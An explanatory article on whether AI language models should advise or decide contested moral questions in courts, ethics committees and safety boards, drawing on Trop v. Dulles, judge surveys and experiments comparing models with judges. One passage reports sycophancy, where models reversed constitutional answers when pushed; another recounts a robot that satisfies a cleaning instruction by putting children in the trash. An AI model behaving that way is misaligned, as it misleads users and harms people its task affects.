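# Using AI to support decisions on contested moral questions in courts, ethics committees and safety boards

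## Decisions that turn on contested values

Much of the work of courts, ethics committees and safety boards is establishing facts and applying rules to them. But the rules contain words such as "cruel", "reasonable" and "acceptable", which people interpret differently even when they agree about everything else. Members of these bodies now consult artificial intelligence (AI) systems in their work, mostly programs that answer written questions in fluent prose. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such a program should answer questions of value, advise the people who answer them, or stay out of the matter.

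### A deserter's citizenship

In 1944 Albert Trop, a private in the US Army, escaped from a military stockade in Casablanca and stayed away for about a day. A court-martial convicted him of desertion and sentenced him to three years' hard labour. Eight years later he applied for a passport and learned that the conviction had also cost him his citizenship. His challenge reached the US Supreme Court as *Trop v. Dulles* (1958). The court had to decide whether taking away his citizenship was among the "cruel and unusual punishments" that the Eighth Amendment forbids.

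The facts and the legal text partly guided the decision. The justices knew what Trop had done and that the penalty could leave him without a country. They also had a United Nations survey of 84 countries, only two of which took citizenship away for desertion, and that bears on whether the penalty was "unusual". The legal text made cruelty the test, so the court could not simply ask whether the penalty would deter deserters, but the text does not define cruelty.

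The remaining disagreement was about values, since neither side had the facts wrong. Chief Justice Earl Warren, writing for four of the five justices in the majority, thought that expelling a man from political society altogether was more primitive than torture. Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for the four dissenters, pointed out that the law allowed the army to execute wartime deserters, and asked how losing citizenship could be worse than death.

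A question like this is a contested value question, meaning that informed, sincere people answer it differently because they hold or rank values differently, even when they agree on the facts. A reasonable disagreement is one that persists even though people reason competently and in good faith. Many disagreements about values are not reasonable in this sense, because one side has misread the evidence or is arguing in bad faith.

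### Being unsure what one ought to do

Warren and Frankfurter disagreed with each other, but a single judge can also be torn. Normative uncertainty is one decision maker's uncertainty about what he or she ought to do, and it can remain even when that person knows all the facts. The legal scholar Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, explains it with a self-driving car that must either stay on course and hit five people or turn and hit one. Good sensors could establish the speed, the road conditions and the likely injuries, but the owner might still not know which rule the car should follow.

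Judges face the same difficulty, even when a case raises no obviously moral issue. Someone who believes that judges should keep morality out of their rulings holds a strong view about what judges ought to do, and may come to doubt it. Cox describes a judge who feels sure how a case should be decided but finds that the opinion "won't write" because her views on the separate legal issues do not lead to the result she thinks is right. Philosophers have proposed methods for acting under this kind of doubt, but they disagree about the methods too.

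Normative uncertainty is different from disagreement, though the two are easily confused. Nine judges can split five to four even when each is certain, and a judge sitting alone can be uncertain. A vote can settle a disagreement between judges, but it doesn't resolve any uncertainty they have about the moral question.

Another neighbouring problem is the technical one that engineers call value alignment, which means getting a machine to do what its designers want. Cox takes an example from a children's television programme in which children tell a robot to make sure they never need to clean their playroom again. The robot works out that a playroom without children stays clean, and puts the children in the trash. The children had no normative uncertainty. They knew exactly what they wanted, but their instruction failed to capture it. A hospital that asks a vendor for a "fair" system to allocate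 intensive-care beds may have the opposite problem, in that it does not know what to specify even though the engineers could build whatever it chose.

### What judges may do with their own values

Formalists hold that judges should apply legal rules and keep their own moral views out of the decision as far as possible. Their main argument in constitutional law is democratic. US federal judges are unelected and serve for life, and reversing a constitutional ruling takes either a later court or an amendment, which needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. AI has revived the idea of law that a machine could apply without any human judgment. The law professors Coan and Surden, in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, observe that the strongest versions of formalism imagined such law, and they trace the formalist ambition back to Jeremy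 Bentham.

Under originalism, the best-known formalist approach in constitutional law, judges interpret a constitution by the meaning its text had for the public when it was adopted. An originalist judge in Trop's case would ask what Americans of 1791 understood "cruel and unusual" to cover, and whether stripping a man of citizenship falls within it. Originalists concede that the historical evidence is sometimes unclear and that applying old words to new facts takes judgment, but they want to keep that judgment to a minimum. Other formalists follow an older school of judicial restraint, which holds that judges should defer to the legislature unless a constitutional violation is beyond dispute. Frankfurter took this approach in his dissent.

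Realists answer that judges cannot avoid moral and political judgment and sometimes should exercise it. They point to political scientists' finding that Supreme Court justices' votes closely track ideology, and to constitutional phrases too vague to settle hard cases. Their argument that is hardest for their opponents to answer is that choosing originalism over its rivals is itself a moral and political choice, which a judge must defend on those grounds. Many also doubt that deferring to the dead is desirable even where it is possible. Coan and Surden cite the constitutional scholar David Strauss's remark that Americans would never let the voters of Norway or Canada settle their great constitutional debates, even though those voters have far more in common with today's Americans than the framers did. Warren took a realist view in Trop's case when he wrote that the amendment draws its meaning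 from "evolving standards of decency that mark the progress of a maturing society".

This dispute mostly concerns top courts, because they hear more of the hard value questions. When a constitutional question has a clear answer, the parties often never go to court, or a trial judge decides it in a way that almost any colleague would accept. In the cases that reach the Supreme Court, according to Coan and Surden, plausible legal arguments nearly always exist on both sides. The stakes are also higher there, because the Supreme Court's rulings bind the whole country, while a federal appeals court's bind one region and a federal trial court's set no binding precedent. Lower courts have far more cases and far less time for each, which makes a quick and fairly reliable machine more attractive to them and, on most of their questions, less troubling.

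### The bodies that decide

Trial courts hear evidence, find facts and apply law that is usually settled. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) describes much of the work as repetitive: judges read pleadings that can run to hundreds of pages and differ from the last set in a few details. Trial judges still face value questions, for instance when they choose a sentence or decide what is in a child's best interests. Constitutional courts, such as the US Supreme Court or Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, rule on whether laws and official acts comply with a constitution.

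Research ethics committees, called institutional review boards in the United States, review studies on human beings before they begin and can demand changes or refuse permission. They must decide, for example, how much risk a researcher may ask a healthy volunteer to take for the benefit of strangers. Regulations list the factors to consider, but committee members decide how to weigh them. Hospital ethics committees usually only advise. For example, when a family wants life support to continue but the doctors think it prolongs suffering to no purpose, the committee helps them reason about the decision.

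"Safety board" is a looser term for bodies that decide or recommend whether a risky activity may go on. During a drug trial, a monitoring board reviews interim results and advises whether to stop. A review board at an AI company may have to judge whether a new model is safe enough to release. These boards work with more numbers than ethics committees do, which can make the value question harder to notice. Statisticians can estimate the chance that a drug is harming patients, but the board needs a value judgment to decide how high that chance must be to justify ending a trial that may be helping other patients.

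### How a language model arrives at an answer

A large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is an AI system that is trained on text and answers written prompts in words. In training, an algorithm uses billions of pages to adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next word well. Developers then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers, which shapes its manner and can also shape which side its answers favour on a disputed question. When a judge types in a query, the model calculates the probability of each possible next word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Recent models also write out long stretches of working in this way before they answer. The picking usually involves some chance, so the same question can produce different answers.

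Every word in a prompt can affect a model's answer. Coan and Surden give the example of "What is a crane?", which calls for one answer after a passage about building sites and another after a passage about wetlands. This sensitivity to context makes the models useful, but it also means that the wording of a value question can build in a contested choice. Suppose a judge asks whether it is cruel to take away a deserter's citizenship, and a colleague asks whether the public of 1791 would have understood the Eighth Amendment to forbid it. The colleague has chosen originalism, perhaps without noticing, and the model's answer will start from that choice.

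The user's opinions also affect the answer. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its answer towards what the user seems to want or has just argued. Coan and Surden tested two 2024 models, since replaced, and both reversed their answers in every constitutional case when given standard counterarguments. The prose reads as confidently after the reversal as before it. This encourages false certainty, in which someone presents or accepts an answer as more settled than the reasons for it allow.

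### From summary to verdict

People can use the same model modestly or ambitiously, and most disputes about AI in judging depend on which use the disputants have in mind. In a modest use, a judge might upload several dozen amicus briefs (submissions from outsiders with an interest in the case) and ask for a summary of the main arguments in a few lines each. In a somewhat more ambitious use, a law clerk (a junior lawyer who assists a judge) might paste in a draft passage on a difficult point and ask where the reasoning is weak. Coan and Surden see no difficult theoretical problem in either use. That seems right for criticising a draft, since by then a person has already formed a view. But they are a little too relaxed about summaries, because a judge cannot give weight to an argument she never sees, and choosing what to leave out partly involves deciding what matters.

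The next task is drafting, where the choice of words carries authority that a research memo lacks. The words of an order bind the parties, and lower courts will parse an appeal court's phrases for years. Coan and Surden still think humans keep the power to interpret when a model does the drafting, provided that someone gives it detailed instructions and thoroughly revises the result.

In uses that go beyond drafting, the user asks the model how to decide the case, or one question within it, and treats the reply as a recommendation or, at the extreme, as the ruling itself.

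An AI adviser supplies arguments, objections, summaries or recommendations to a person who makes the decision. An AI decider is a system whose output is the decision, or whose output people adopt without independent judgment. The same software can fill either role, depending on how people use its output. Automation bias, people's tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough, can turn an adviser into a decider without anyone choosing that.

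Two worries grow along this range. People subject to a ruling want what Cox calls an aligned explanation, a stated justification that matches the actual reasons for the decision. They may also want someone to blame if it goes wrong, but there may be a responsibility gap, where a harmful outcome involved a machine and no person can fairly be held to answer for it.

### How much judges use AI now

The most careful survey of American judges' use of AI is *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Northwestern University and Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in Texas. They drew a random sample of 502 from 1,738 serving federal judges, and 112 replied between 2 and 19 December 2025. Of those who replied, more than 60% had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily, and 38.4% never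 had.

The judges surveyed used AI mostly for modest tasks. Of the 110 who answered a question about purposes, 30% used it for legal research and 15.5% for reviewing documents. Two judges (1.8%) used it to draft documents filed in cases, five (4.5%) to inform decisions and two (1.8%) to make them. The questionnaire did not explain what "make decisions" meant, so the two who chose it may have had something quite minor in mind.

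Even the basic rate of AI use is uncertain. When asked what they used AI for, 51% of respondents said they did not use it in their work, but fifteen of them had just reported using one of the listed tools. Jaitley and colleagues put the margin of error at about nine percentage points either way, which does not account for possible differences between judges who answer surveys about AI and those who don't. They also learned least about the judges who most often face contested value questions, because six appeals judges replied and the Supreme Court was outside the sample.

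A third of judges permit or encourage their staff to use AI, a fifth formally prohibit it, and about a quarter have no official policy. One judge who allows AI for research added, "we make the decision. We write the opinions." Practice may have changed since December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) reports that by March 2026 federal judges were trying AI for jury instructions, procedural histories and questions to ask at hearings, and that one magistrate judge in Florida had used a tool during a hearing to research a point that came up.

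The evidence is thinner for state courts, which employ most American judges. The latest survey, the Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026), was published in August with the National Center for State Courts and drew online responses from 116 judges, clerks, administrators and other staff. The report does not mention random selection, and Thomson Reuters sells AI tools to courts. About half of the judges and law clerks surveyed used AI for legal research. Just over 10% of all respondents said that their court had built AI into its operations, but the great majority used it themselves, mostly through public tools such as ChatGPT. One judge who had lost a clerk to funding problems was using AI to transcribe hearings and to compare material with case law and statutes, so staff shortages can evidently lead judges to use AI for more substantive work.

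In the institute's previous survey, conducted in March and April 2025, 17% of the 443 respondents said their court was using generative AI, as LawSites reported in *U.S. State Courts Cautiously Approach AI Despite Efficiency Promises and Staffing Crises* (2025). The question was different, so the two years' figures do not show a trend.

Ferrari and colleagues report that Brazilian courts, which face one of the world's highest litigation rates, are building their own generative AI systems under rules that ban some uses, including predicting from personality traits whether someone will reoffend. In China, court software finds similar past cases and drafts judgments. In Pakistan, judges have taken part in a test of an AI assistant called JudgeGPT.

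## The case for letting AI give the answer

In almost every court, a person still signs the ruling, and most lawyers want to keep it that way. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* reports that experts at an event there agreed a language model should not have the final say in a legal dispute. Few people wholeheartedly defend the opposite view, but the arguments for it are serious, and some come from scholars who don't want to replace judges.

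### A right to a better decision

If a program rejects a woman's asylum claim, she might protest that she had a right to have a human decide it. *A Right to a Human Decision*, by the legal scholar Aziz Huq, examines what could justify such a right. A human might be more accurate overall, might let her take part and give her reasons, might attend to her as an individual, or might spare other people some harmful side effect. Huq concluded that none of these supports a general right to a human decision. Cary Coglianese, a scholar of regulation, takes up that conclusion in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), arguing that people should insist on better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

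Supporters of what Cox calls the Better Decision Argument respond to every objection by comparing machines with human officials. When critics object that AI is opaque, biased or an affront to dignity, supporters reply that a judge's thinking is also hidden and that human officials have long records of bias and indignity. On this view, each objection becomes a demand for more openness, less bias or more respect, which a machine might one day meet better than a person does. Cox notes that supporters regard the remaining limits on machines as technical, not moral.

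If this argument justifies using machines, it also implies that people have a grievance when they lose in a court that kept its human process after a machine had proved better.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) reply that automation changes the decision itself, because automated systems rely on whatever is easy to quantify and leave out the rest. This objection is strong against a tool that reduces a defendant to a risk score, but weaker against a language model, which can read the whole file, including the letters from the defendant's mother. Solove and Matsumi also doubt that algorithms are ready for the emotional and moral side of decisions about people, and being able to read more of the file doesn't resolve that doubt.

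The harder problem is defining "better". Huq writes largely about predictive tools, and later events often show whether a prediction was right. If a program predicts that a defendant will return for trial, the court can wait to see whether that happens. No later event could have shown whether Warren or Frankfurter was right about Albert Trop. Cox objects that people who are unsure what "better" means should not just pick a standard and build it in.

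### The luck of the draw

Another argument for machines can be made without agreeing on how to measure a good decision. Human judgments contain what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls "unwanted variability", which he argues algorithms, unlike humans, can remove.

Suppose two soldiers desert for a day in identical circumstances. One keeps his citizenship because his judge thinks like Warren, while the other loses his because his judge thinks like Frankfurter. Even someone with no opinion about cruelty can see that the second soldier has a complaint. So the argument from consistency applies to contested value questions as well as settled ones, and it may matter more for contested ones because judges have more room to differ.

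Irrelevant details also influence judges. On the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, researchers describe asking judges whether a jail could strip-search every new inmate. The judges were more likely to find the policy unconstitutional when the challenger was a female student arrested at a protest than when it was a man arrested for a violent crime, even though they knew the ruling would apply to all inmates. In another case, they were more willing to admit drug evidence when the drug was heroin than when it was two marijuana cigarettes, although the type of drug had no bearing on the legal question.

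AI would make decisions more consistent only if its own answers were consistent. Language models' answers can change with the wording of a question, which is one reason Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, warn against treating the models as authorities on legal meaning. Advocates of consistency therefore need a court to standardize the prompt as well as the model.

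### Kieffaber's Judge.AI

Textualists are formalists who hold that judges should apply the words of a law as an ordinary reader would understand them. Kieffaber (2025) argues in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism* that textualists cannot consistently object to an AI judge.

Kieffaber imagines a democracy founded in 2030, where human legislators write the laws and a state language model called Judge.AI applies them. A citizen can type in something she is thinking of doing and learn whether it is legal, and why. If she goes ahead and the state prosecutes her, the ruling will match that answer. Case law disappears, along with judges and lawyers. Kieffaber tells readers to assume the system works, and asks whether the country is a utopia or a dystopia.

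Kieffaber argues that a textualist has to see a world with Judge.AI as a utopia. Textualists usually defend their method by saying it makes law more predictable, more legitimate and more democratic, and Kieffaber tries to show that legitimacy and democracy matter only because they make law predictable. On this argument, people want law to be legitimate so that others will obey it, and they want obedience because lawlessness is unpredictable. Democracy's value can't come from the goodness of its laws, since a majority can vote for anything, so it must come from letting citizens know in advance what the state will do to them. No human court could tell them that as reliably as Judge.AI. Readers who still object must think that some of its rulings would be wrong or merciless, but that is a moral objection, and textualists say that morality is not a judge's concern.

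Kieffaber finds support in Antonin Scalia, the justice who did most to make textualism respectable. Scalia said a judge in Nazi Germany who was required to send people to their deaths would have to resign. He did not say the judge should stay and bend the law. Kieffaber infers that Scalia kept morality out of the judge's job altogether, and calls it "the kind of job a machine can do".

Textualists can escape this trap by admitting that they value several things and would give up some predictability for the others. Kieffaber insists that no such middle position exists, though lawyers take it every day. For contested value questions, the larger problem is the assumption that Judge.AI "interprets words with perfect mathematical accuracy". If the new country's legislators ban "cruel" punishments, a soldier can find out beforehand what Judge.AI will count as cruel. That would be better than what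 happened to Trop, who discovered he had lost his citizenship when he asked for a passport. But the legislators left the meaning of cruelty open, so somebody else, or chance effects of its training, must have settled what Judge.AI takes the word to mean.

### Unikowsky's tests on the Supreme Court

Adam Unikowsky, a lawyer who argues cases before the Supreme Court, tried something like Judge.AI on real disputes. In June 2024 he downloaded the briefs in all 37 cases that the court had so far decided on the merits that term, and gave them to Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's best model. Claude decided 27 of the cases the same way the court had. In the other ten, Unikowsky often found Claude's analysis more persuasive than the court's, and in at least one the court had sent the case back without answering the question. Marginal Revolution's *Claude 3 for SCOTUS?* (2024) quotes his conclusion that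 Claude was "fully capable of acting as a Supreme Court Justice right now".

A person who wrote "reversed" on every file would have done about as well as the AI's 27 out of 37 (73%), because the Supreme Court has in recent years reversed the lower court in about seven cases out of ten. Unikowsky's opinion of the reasoning is better evidence because he is an expert, but he is only one reader. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, object that proponents have no plausible account of what makes a legal interpretation legitimate, beyond convincing wording.

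Unikowsky's later work has kept the justices aware of the idea. Elena Kagan told a judicial conference in July 2025 that Claude had done an excellent job on a dispute about a defendant's right to confront witnesses, according to a Bloomberg Law story that the blog Centennial Man (2025) reposted. Kagan was well placed to judge because she had written both majority and dissenting opinions on that right. The same month, Unikowsky had Claude Opus 4 answer the questions that the justices had asked him in a real case, and said that a robot lawyer would be an above-average advocate. Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, found many of the answers plausible but add that Claude sometimes missed the point of a question and that the audio needed a lot of editing. By the time Unikowsky argued an arbitration case before the court in March 2026, his work on AI had made headlines, according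 to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

A model's ability to analyse a dispute well or argue one side of it, as law clerks and advocates do, does not show that anyone should adopt its vote.

### A war crimes appeal

Controlled experiments are more informative because researchers can change only one feature of a case. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, of the University of Chicago Law School, have run two. Both reuse cases that other scholars had given to federal judges.

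In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) asked 31 US federal judges to decide an appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. The case file had four versions. The defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, in legally irrelevant ways, and the available precedent either supported the lower court's decision or went against it. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the decision differed by 45% between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more.

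The judges' written reasons never mentioned the defendant's characteristics. They discussed the precedent, which had no visible effect on the decisions, and other acceptable considerations. This is unusually good evidence that human judges' reasoning is opaque too.

*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) reported that 91 students from elite American law schools were influenced by precedent but not by sympathy, the opposite of the pattern in judges.

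In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) then gave the case to GPT-4o, a 2024 model that OpenAI has since replaced. Much like the students, GPT-4o followed the precedent closely and ignored sympathy. Posner and Saran tried to make it behave more like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by telling it outright to take sympathy into account. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a post that Claude drafted and Posner and Saran edited, reports that GPT-4o would acknowledge the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant.

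Each of the four versions went to only about eight of the 31 judges, so the size of the sympathy effect is uncertain. The evidence that precedent had little effect is stronger. Spamann and colleagues (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, gave a similar appeal to 299 judges from seven countries and again found that precedent made no real difference.

### A car accident between two states

Posner and Saran's second paper, *Silicon Formalism*, uses a more routine case and reports a more striking result. The case comes from Klerman and Spamann (2022), *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, which gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a lawsuit over a car accident. The accident happened in Kansas or Nebraska, both parties lived in the other of those two states, and the judge sat in Wyoming or South Dakota. The judges had to decide which state's law governed. Wyoming has a firm rule that the law of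 the place of the accident applies. South Dakota uses a looser standard, applying the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. The researchers also varied which party was more sympathetic.

GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in the second half of 2025, chose the legally correct answer 100% of the time, compared with 52% for the judges. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, though some other models did. GPT-5 was as reliable under South Dakota's standard as under Wyoming's rule.

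The judges had only two states to choose between, so random guessing would have scored about 50%. This makes their result look poor, but a consistent preference for full compensation could also produce such a score. In an earlier version of their paper, Klerman and Spamann reported that many judges awarded the victim full compensation even when the law seemed to require a cap on damages. A judge who always did that would be right only when the law allowed full compensation, which is about half the time in an evenly balanced experiment.

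Klerman and Spamann also found no evidence that sympathy for one party affected the judges. Their experiment, the larger of the two American ones, therefore supports the complaint that judges don't reliably follow the law, but not the complaint that they favour the people they like.

### Error or wisdom

A *Washington Post* column, excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, says the war crimes result shows either the "manifest fallibility of human judges or their superior wisdom". Advocates of letting AI decide favour the first reading. In their view, the law gave an answer, the model found it, and the judges missed it or let a likeable defendant distract them.

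Posner and Saran lean toward human judges when discussing their first experiment. In a passage quoted by Norton (2025), a federal bankruptcy judge, they write that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because judges can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad outcome. They see a clue in the fact that GPT-4o decided like a law student, since it must then be a worse judge than the human judges unless students are better at judging. They are more guarded about the car accident. They count any departure from the law as an error but allow that a judge applying a loose standard may be using discretion that the standard grants. They leave open whether models that never depart from the law are better or worse than human judges.

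The argument based on comparing judges with students is weaker than it looks. Experienced judges are better than students at many things, such as running a trial and spotting a bad witness. That doesn't mean every difference between the two groups reflects well on the judges, because experience can also teach people that nobody checks their work.

The experiments support different readings. In the car accident case, some judges may have been exercising wisdom, since a person can reasonably think it unjust to cap the compensation of someone with serious injuries. A formalist will answer that the legislature considered this and enacted the cap anyway. The strip-search rulings are much harder to defend. If the policy is unconstitutional, it is unconstitutional for every inmate, however sympathetic or unsympathetic the plaintiff is. The silence in the war crimes opinions also weakens the case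 for judicial wisdom, because a judge with a good reason to depart from precedent can state it in the opinion, where a higher court can examine it.

That silence may also help explain the model's formalism. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, from the University of Chicago Law School, reports an April 2026 lecture in which Posner said that models learn from the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in published opinions. If judges leave sympathy out of their opinions, those opinions will give a model few examples of sympathy deciding a case.

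### Questions without an answer key

Posner and Saran needed an answer key to give GPT-5 a score of 100%. The choice-of-law problem had one because it is technical, and almost any lawyer with enough time would agree on which of the two states Wyoming's rule points to. Nobody could write such a key for *Trop v. Dulles*. A researcher could record how often a model called the loss of citizenship cruel, but even 100 times out of 100 would show only that the model was consistent.

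Unikowsky's method has the same gap. He used the Supreme Court's own vote as the answer key, but when the justices split five to four over values, agreeing with the majority is a poor test of being right. The experiments therefore support letting a machine decide the technical part of a case, or at least checking a judge's work against the machine's, but they provide very little evidence about the part that depends on values. In the opening of *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran concede that whether the model was the better judge may depend less on progress in AI than on questions about the nature of law that scholars have failed to settle for centuries.

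Posner does not expect AI to replace judges. In the lecture he said that models cannot reliably explain what produced their answers, and that courts are part of a system of institutions and political pressures that would be hard to reproduce. His remark most relevant to contested values was about cases that could go either way: "I want a human to flip the coin so ..."

If a case really is a toss-up, a machine's coin flip is as fair as a judge's, and Sunstein's argument would favour flipping once and applying the result to everyone. Posner still prefers a judge because people can press her to defend her choice, and other judges can write against it. Frankfurter's dissent did not help the army in 1958, but it left later lawyers a reasoned case for the losing side.

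### Whether the standard is the right one

Consistent rulings are good only if the standard behind them is good. A court that gives every deserter the same wrong answer is consistent, but it wrongs all of them. When human judges disagree, at least some litigants get the right answer, and a higher court can see from the conflicting rulings that something needs attention. If every courtroom used the same model, the rulings would no longer conflict, and higher courts would lose this way of noticing problems.

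Advocates argue that a fixed standard is easier to correct than many people's private ones, because nobody can revise preferences that a judge never admits to. The New Digest's *AI and The Ordinance of Reason* describes this advantage in a model of the Supreme Court. The model's builders wrote their choices about what the court should consider into the code, and they say "it's what we could amend if we wanted". In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?*, Huq argues that letting individuals contest a machine's decisions one at a time can make the overall results worse. If a program grades school essays, for example, the parents who complain may be mostly wealthy, and sympathetic human reviewers may raise low marks that were correct. Huq would have reviewers look at the tool's whole record and its capacity for improvement.

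This is a good reply, and it works best for a purpose-built system whose criteria people can read. A general language model's standard for cruelty, if it has one, lies in billions of numbers, and outsiders can find it only by asking many questions and looking for a pattern. A court could publish written instructions for the model, but a word like "cruel" in those instructions would need interpreting too. The power to amend the criteria also does little for a litigant unless it is held by somebody she can influence, which might be a legislature but would not be a software company. Some critics add that law would lose authority if nobody took responsibility for its judgments, even well-amended ones.

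Public acceptance may also depend on the kind of question. Zhang and Xu (2025), in *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making*, argue that people welcome a machine's consistency in tasks such as contract review but resist it in rulings that need value judgments. Their evidence is a mix of surveys by other researchers, many of them about lawyers' use of software, so it shows at most a tendency. Coglianese thinks the public's preference for human decisions may fade over time.

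AI deciders may first come into regular use in private arbitration, where the American Arbitration Association has developed an AI-driven platform intended to make rulings faster and much cheaper. Unlike a soldier who faces the loss of his citizenship, two companies in a contract dispute can study the system's standard and agree to it before they start, which addresses much of the worry about who chose it.

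## The case for AI as an adviser to human judges

Albert Trop never agreed to let software decide his case, as two companies in a dispute might. Some scholars who would leave a case like his to human judges still think those judges could benefit from arguing it through with an AI before they rule.

### A critic that doesn't tire

In 1958, Earl Warren had Frankfurter on the same court to argue against his draft. A language model asked for the best reply might well have come up with Frankfurter's point about execution. That kind of help would be more useful to a trial judge, who sits alone and may have heard from one good lawyer and one bad one, or from a defendant with no lawyer at all. She could ask a model for objections at any hour, as often as she liked, and she would still make the decision.

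In *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, Re (2024) describes how a judge could improve her thinking by asking an AI for arguments on both sides, research that the parties had missed, or the weak passages in her draft. Re thinks this would help most when one party can't afford good representation, since judges now tend to hear the best version of an argument from whoever can pay for it. Scholars of research ethics have proposed a similar assistant, Chat-IRB, for ethics committees.

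Cox extends the idea to moral questions and suggests that judges could use language models as "interlocutors", pointing out that the models can now reproduce moral argument roughly as well as a philosophy undergraduate. Most writers have assumed that a machine could help with a moral decision only by supplying facts and predictions. In Cox's proposal, a model could also identify flaws in a judge's reasoning, or principles she holds that will conflict. For example, a judge might believe that no punishment should destroy a person's legal status, and also that an army may execute deserters. She could ask the model for cases that would force her to give up one of these beliefs.

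This kind of help suits a judge with normative uncertainty, who may know her convictions quite well but have little idea what they commit her to across hundreds of possible cases. Cox suggests that a model could help her work out those commitments, and that seeing them might change which cases look easy.

Cox also prefers a conversation to an automated ruling because a machine that applies a fixed rule settles many cases at once, including cases nobody has thought about yet, and the people who chose the rule may have been unsure of it. A judge who talks a case through with a model can decide that case and leave the others open. Cox compares this to what computer scientists call an assistance game, in which a machine tries to help a person without being certain of the person's goal. Good strategies in such a game include acting cautiously and asking questions.

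How much a model helps a judge depends largely on when she consults it. If she asks for the best opposing arguments before she has made up her mind, Re expects some cases to seem harder than they first did. If she instead decides on instinct and then asks for an opinion to match, she loses a check that judges have long relied on. The California judge Roger Traynor called writing an opinion "thinking at its hardest", and it is how judges discover that an opinion "won't write". A model can produce a plausible opinion for almost any conclusion, so fewer drafts will fail in this way. Re thinks judges will often decide first and ask for the opinion afterwards, given their biases and their wish for free time.

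One remedy Re considers is a rule that keeps judges from using powerful writing tools until they have dealt with the opposing arguments. Another is an automatic dissent, written in every case by an AI tool that a neutral party has vetted, which the judges would read before deciding. Re compares this to the devil's advocate, who argued against candidates for sainthood in the Catholic Church. The automatic dissent would help most where a judge sits alone, but it could also show that a case decided unanimously was harder than it seemed.

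A compulsory dissent has a clear advantage over a voluntary critic because the judges who most need to hear the other side are the least likely to ask for it. But Re worries that if both sides' arguments are as persuasive as possible, readers may believe whichever they read first or last.

### A trampoline, a robbery and a dog

At the end of 2023, Chief Justice John Roberts advised "caution and humility" in using AI and predicted that it would significantly affect judges' work, particularly in trial courts (Browning, 2025, *The Dawn of the “AI Judge”?*). Five months later, appeals judge Kevin Newsom published a candid account of consulting ChatGPT.

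In May 2024, the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* James Snell had installed a trampoline at ground level in a customer's yard, with a retaining wall below it and a wooden cap around it. A child was hurt on it and sued. Snell's insurance covered landscaping, so he and his insurer disputed whether the installation counted as landscaping.

Newsom, a textualist, spent hours on the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". Dictionary definitions differed on whether it had to involve plants or improve a place's appearance. He looked at photographs of the trampoline and felt that it wasn't landscaping, but he couldn't say why, and he distrusted a decision based on a gut feeling. Partly as a joke, he then had a clerk ask ChatGPT, "What is the ordinary meaning of 'landscaping'?" The answer covered both practical and decorative changes to land, including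 paths, fences and water features, which matched Newsom's sense of how people use the word. The clerk next asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping. ChatGPT and Google's Bard both answered yes.

None of this affected the result. Snell lost because Alabama law treats an insurance application as part of the policy, and he had stated in his that he did not install recreational equipment. Newsom joined the court's opinion in full and described his experiment in a separate concurrence, where he proposed only that judges should consider whether models might inform their reading of ordinary words. He also wrote that his second question may have been a mistake. Unlike the first, which was a request for evidence about English, it required the model to apply the word to Snell's trampoline, the point in dispute.

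Newsom returned to the subject later in 2024, in *United States v. Deleon*. Joseph Deleon had pointed a gun at a cashier during a robbery, and the sentencing guidelines call for a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" someone. Newsom asked three models, ten times each, what that phrase ordinarily means. The wording of the answers varied, but Newsom thought their similarities might reveal a "common core" of meaning. The models again had no effect on the outcome, because the court's earlier rulings already required the longer sentence. Miller (2025), in *Extraordinary Meaning*, builds on the method, proposing that interpreters generate many answers and sort them into categories to find patterns. But Miller thinks practical problems make widespread use undesirable for now.

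In *Ross v. United States* (2025), judges on opposite sides at the District of Columbia's highest court used ChatGPT. A trial court had convicted Ross of animal cruelty for leaving a dog in a parked car on a very hot day. The majority overturned the conviction for lack of evidence. Judge Joshua Deahl dissented because he thought everyone knows that a hot car is dangerous for a dog. To check his intuition, he asked ChatGPT whether those conditions were harmful to a dog, and the answer was yes. The majority also consulted ChatGPT but was not persuaded. Judge Howard approved of both uses in a concurrence quoted by Cox, writing that "this was no delegation of decision-making".

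Howard's description seems fair. Deahl already had a view, he reported what he had asked, and his colleagues were free to disagree, as they did. It is less clear that ChatGPT's answer was evidence of common knowledge, because the answer of a model trained on veterinary advice might include facts about dogs that most owners don't know.

All three cases concern how people use words or what people know. Cox notes that judges have so far consulted models mostly on such questions, and she thinks these may be the wrong ones to start with. Models sometimes invent facts and sources, which is called hallucination, and Cox suspects this may never go away in work that depends on sources. Hallucination does less harm when a judge asks for an objection to her own reasoning, because she can assess the objection by thinking about it, whereas she would have to look up a precedent to know whether it is real.

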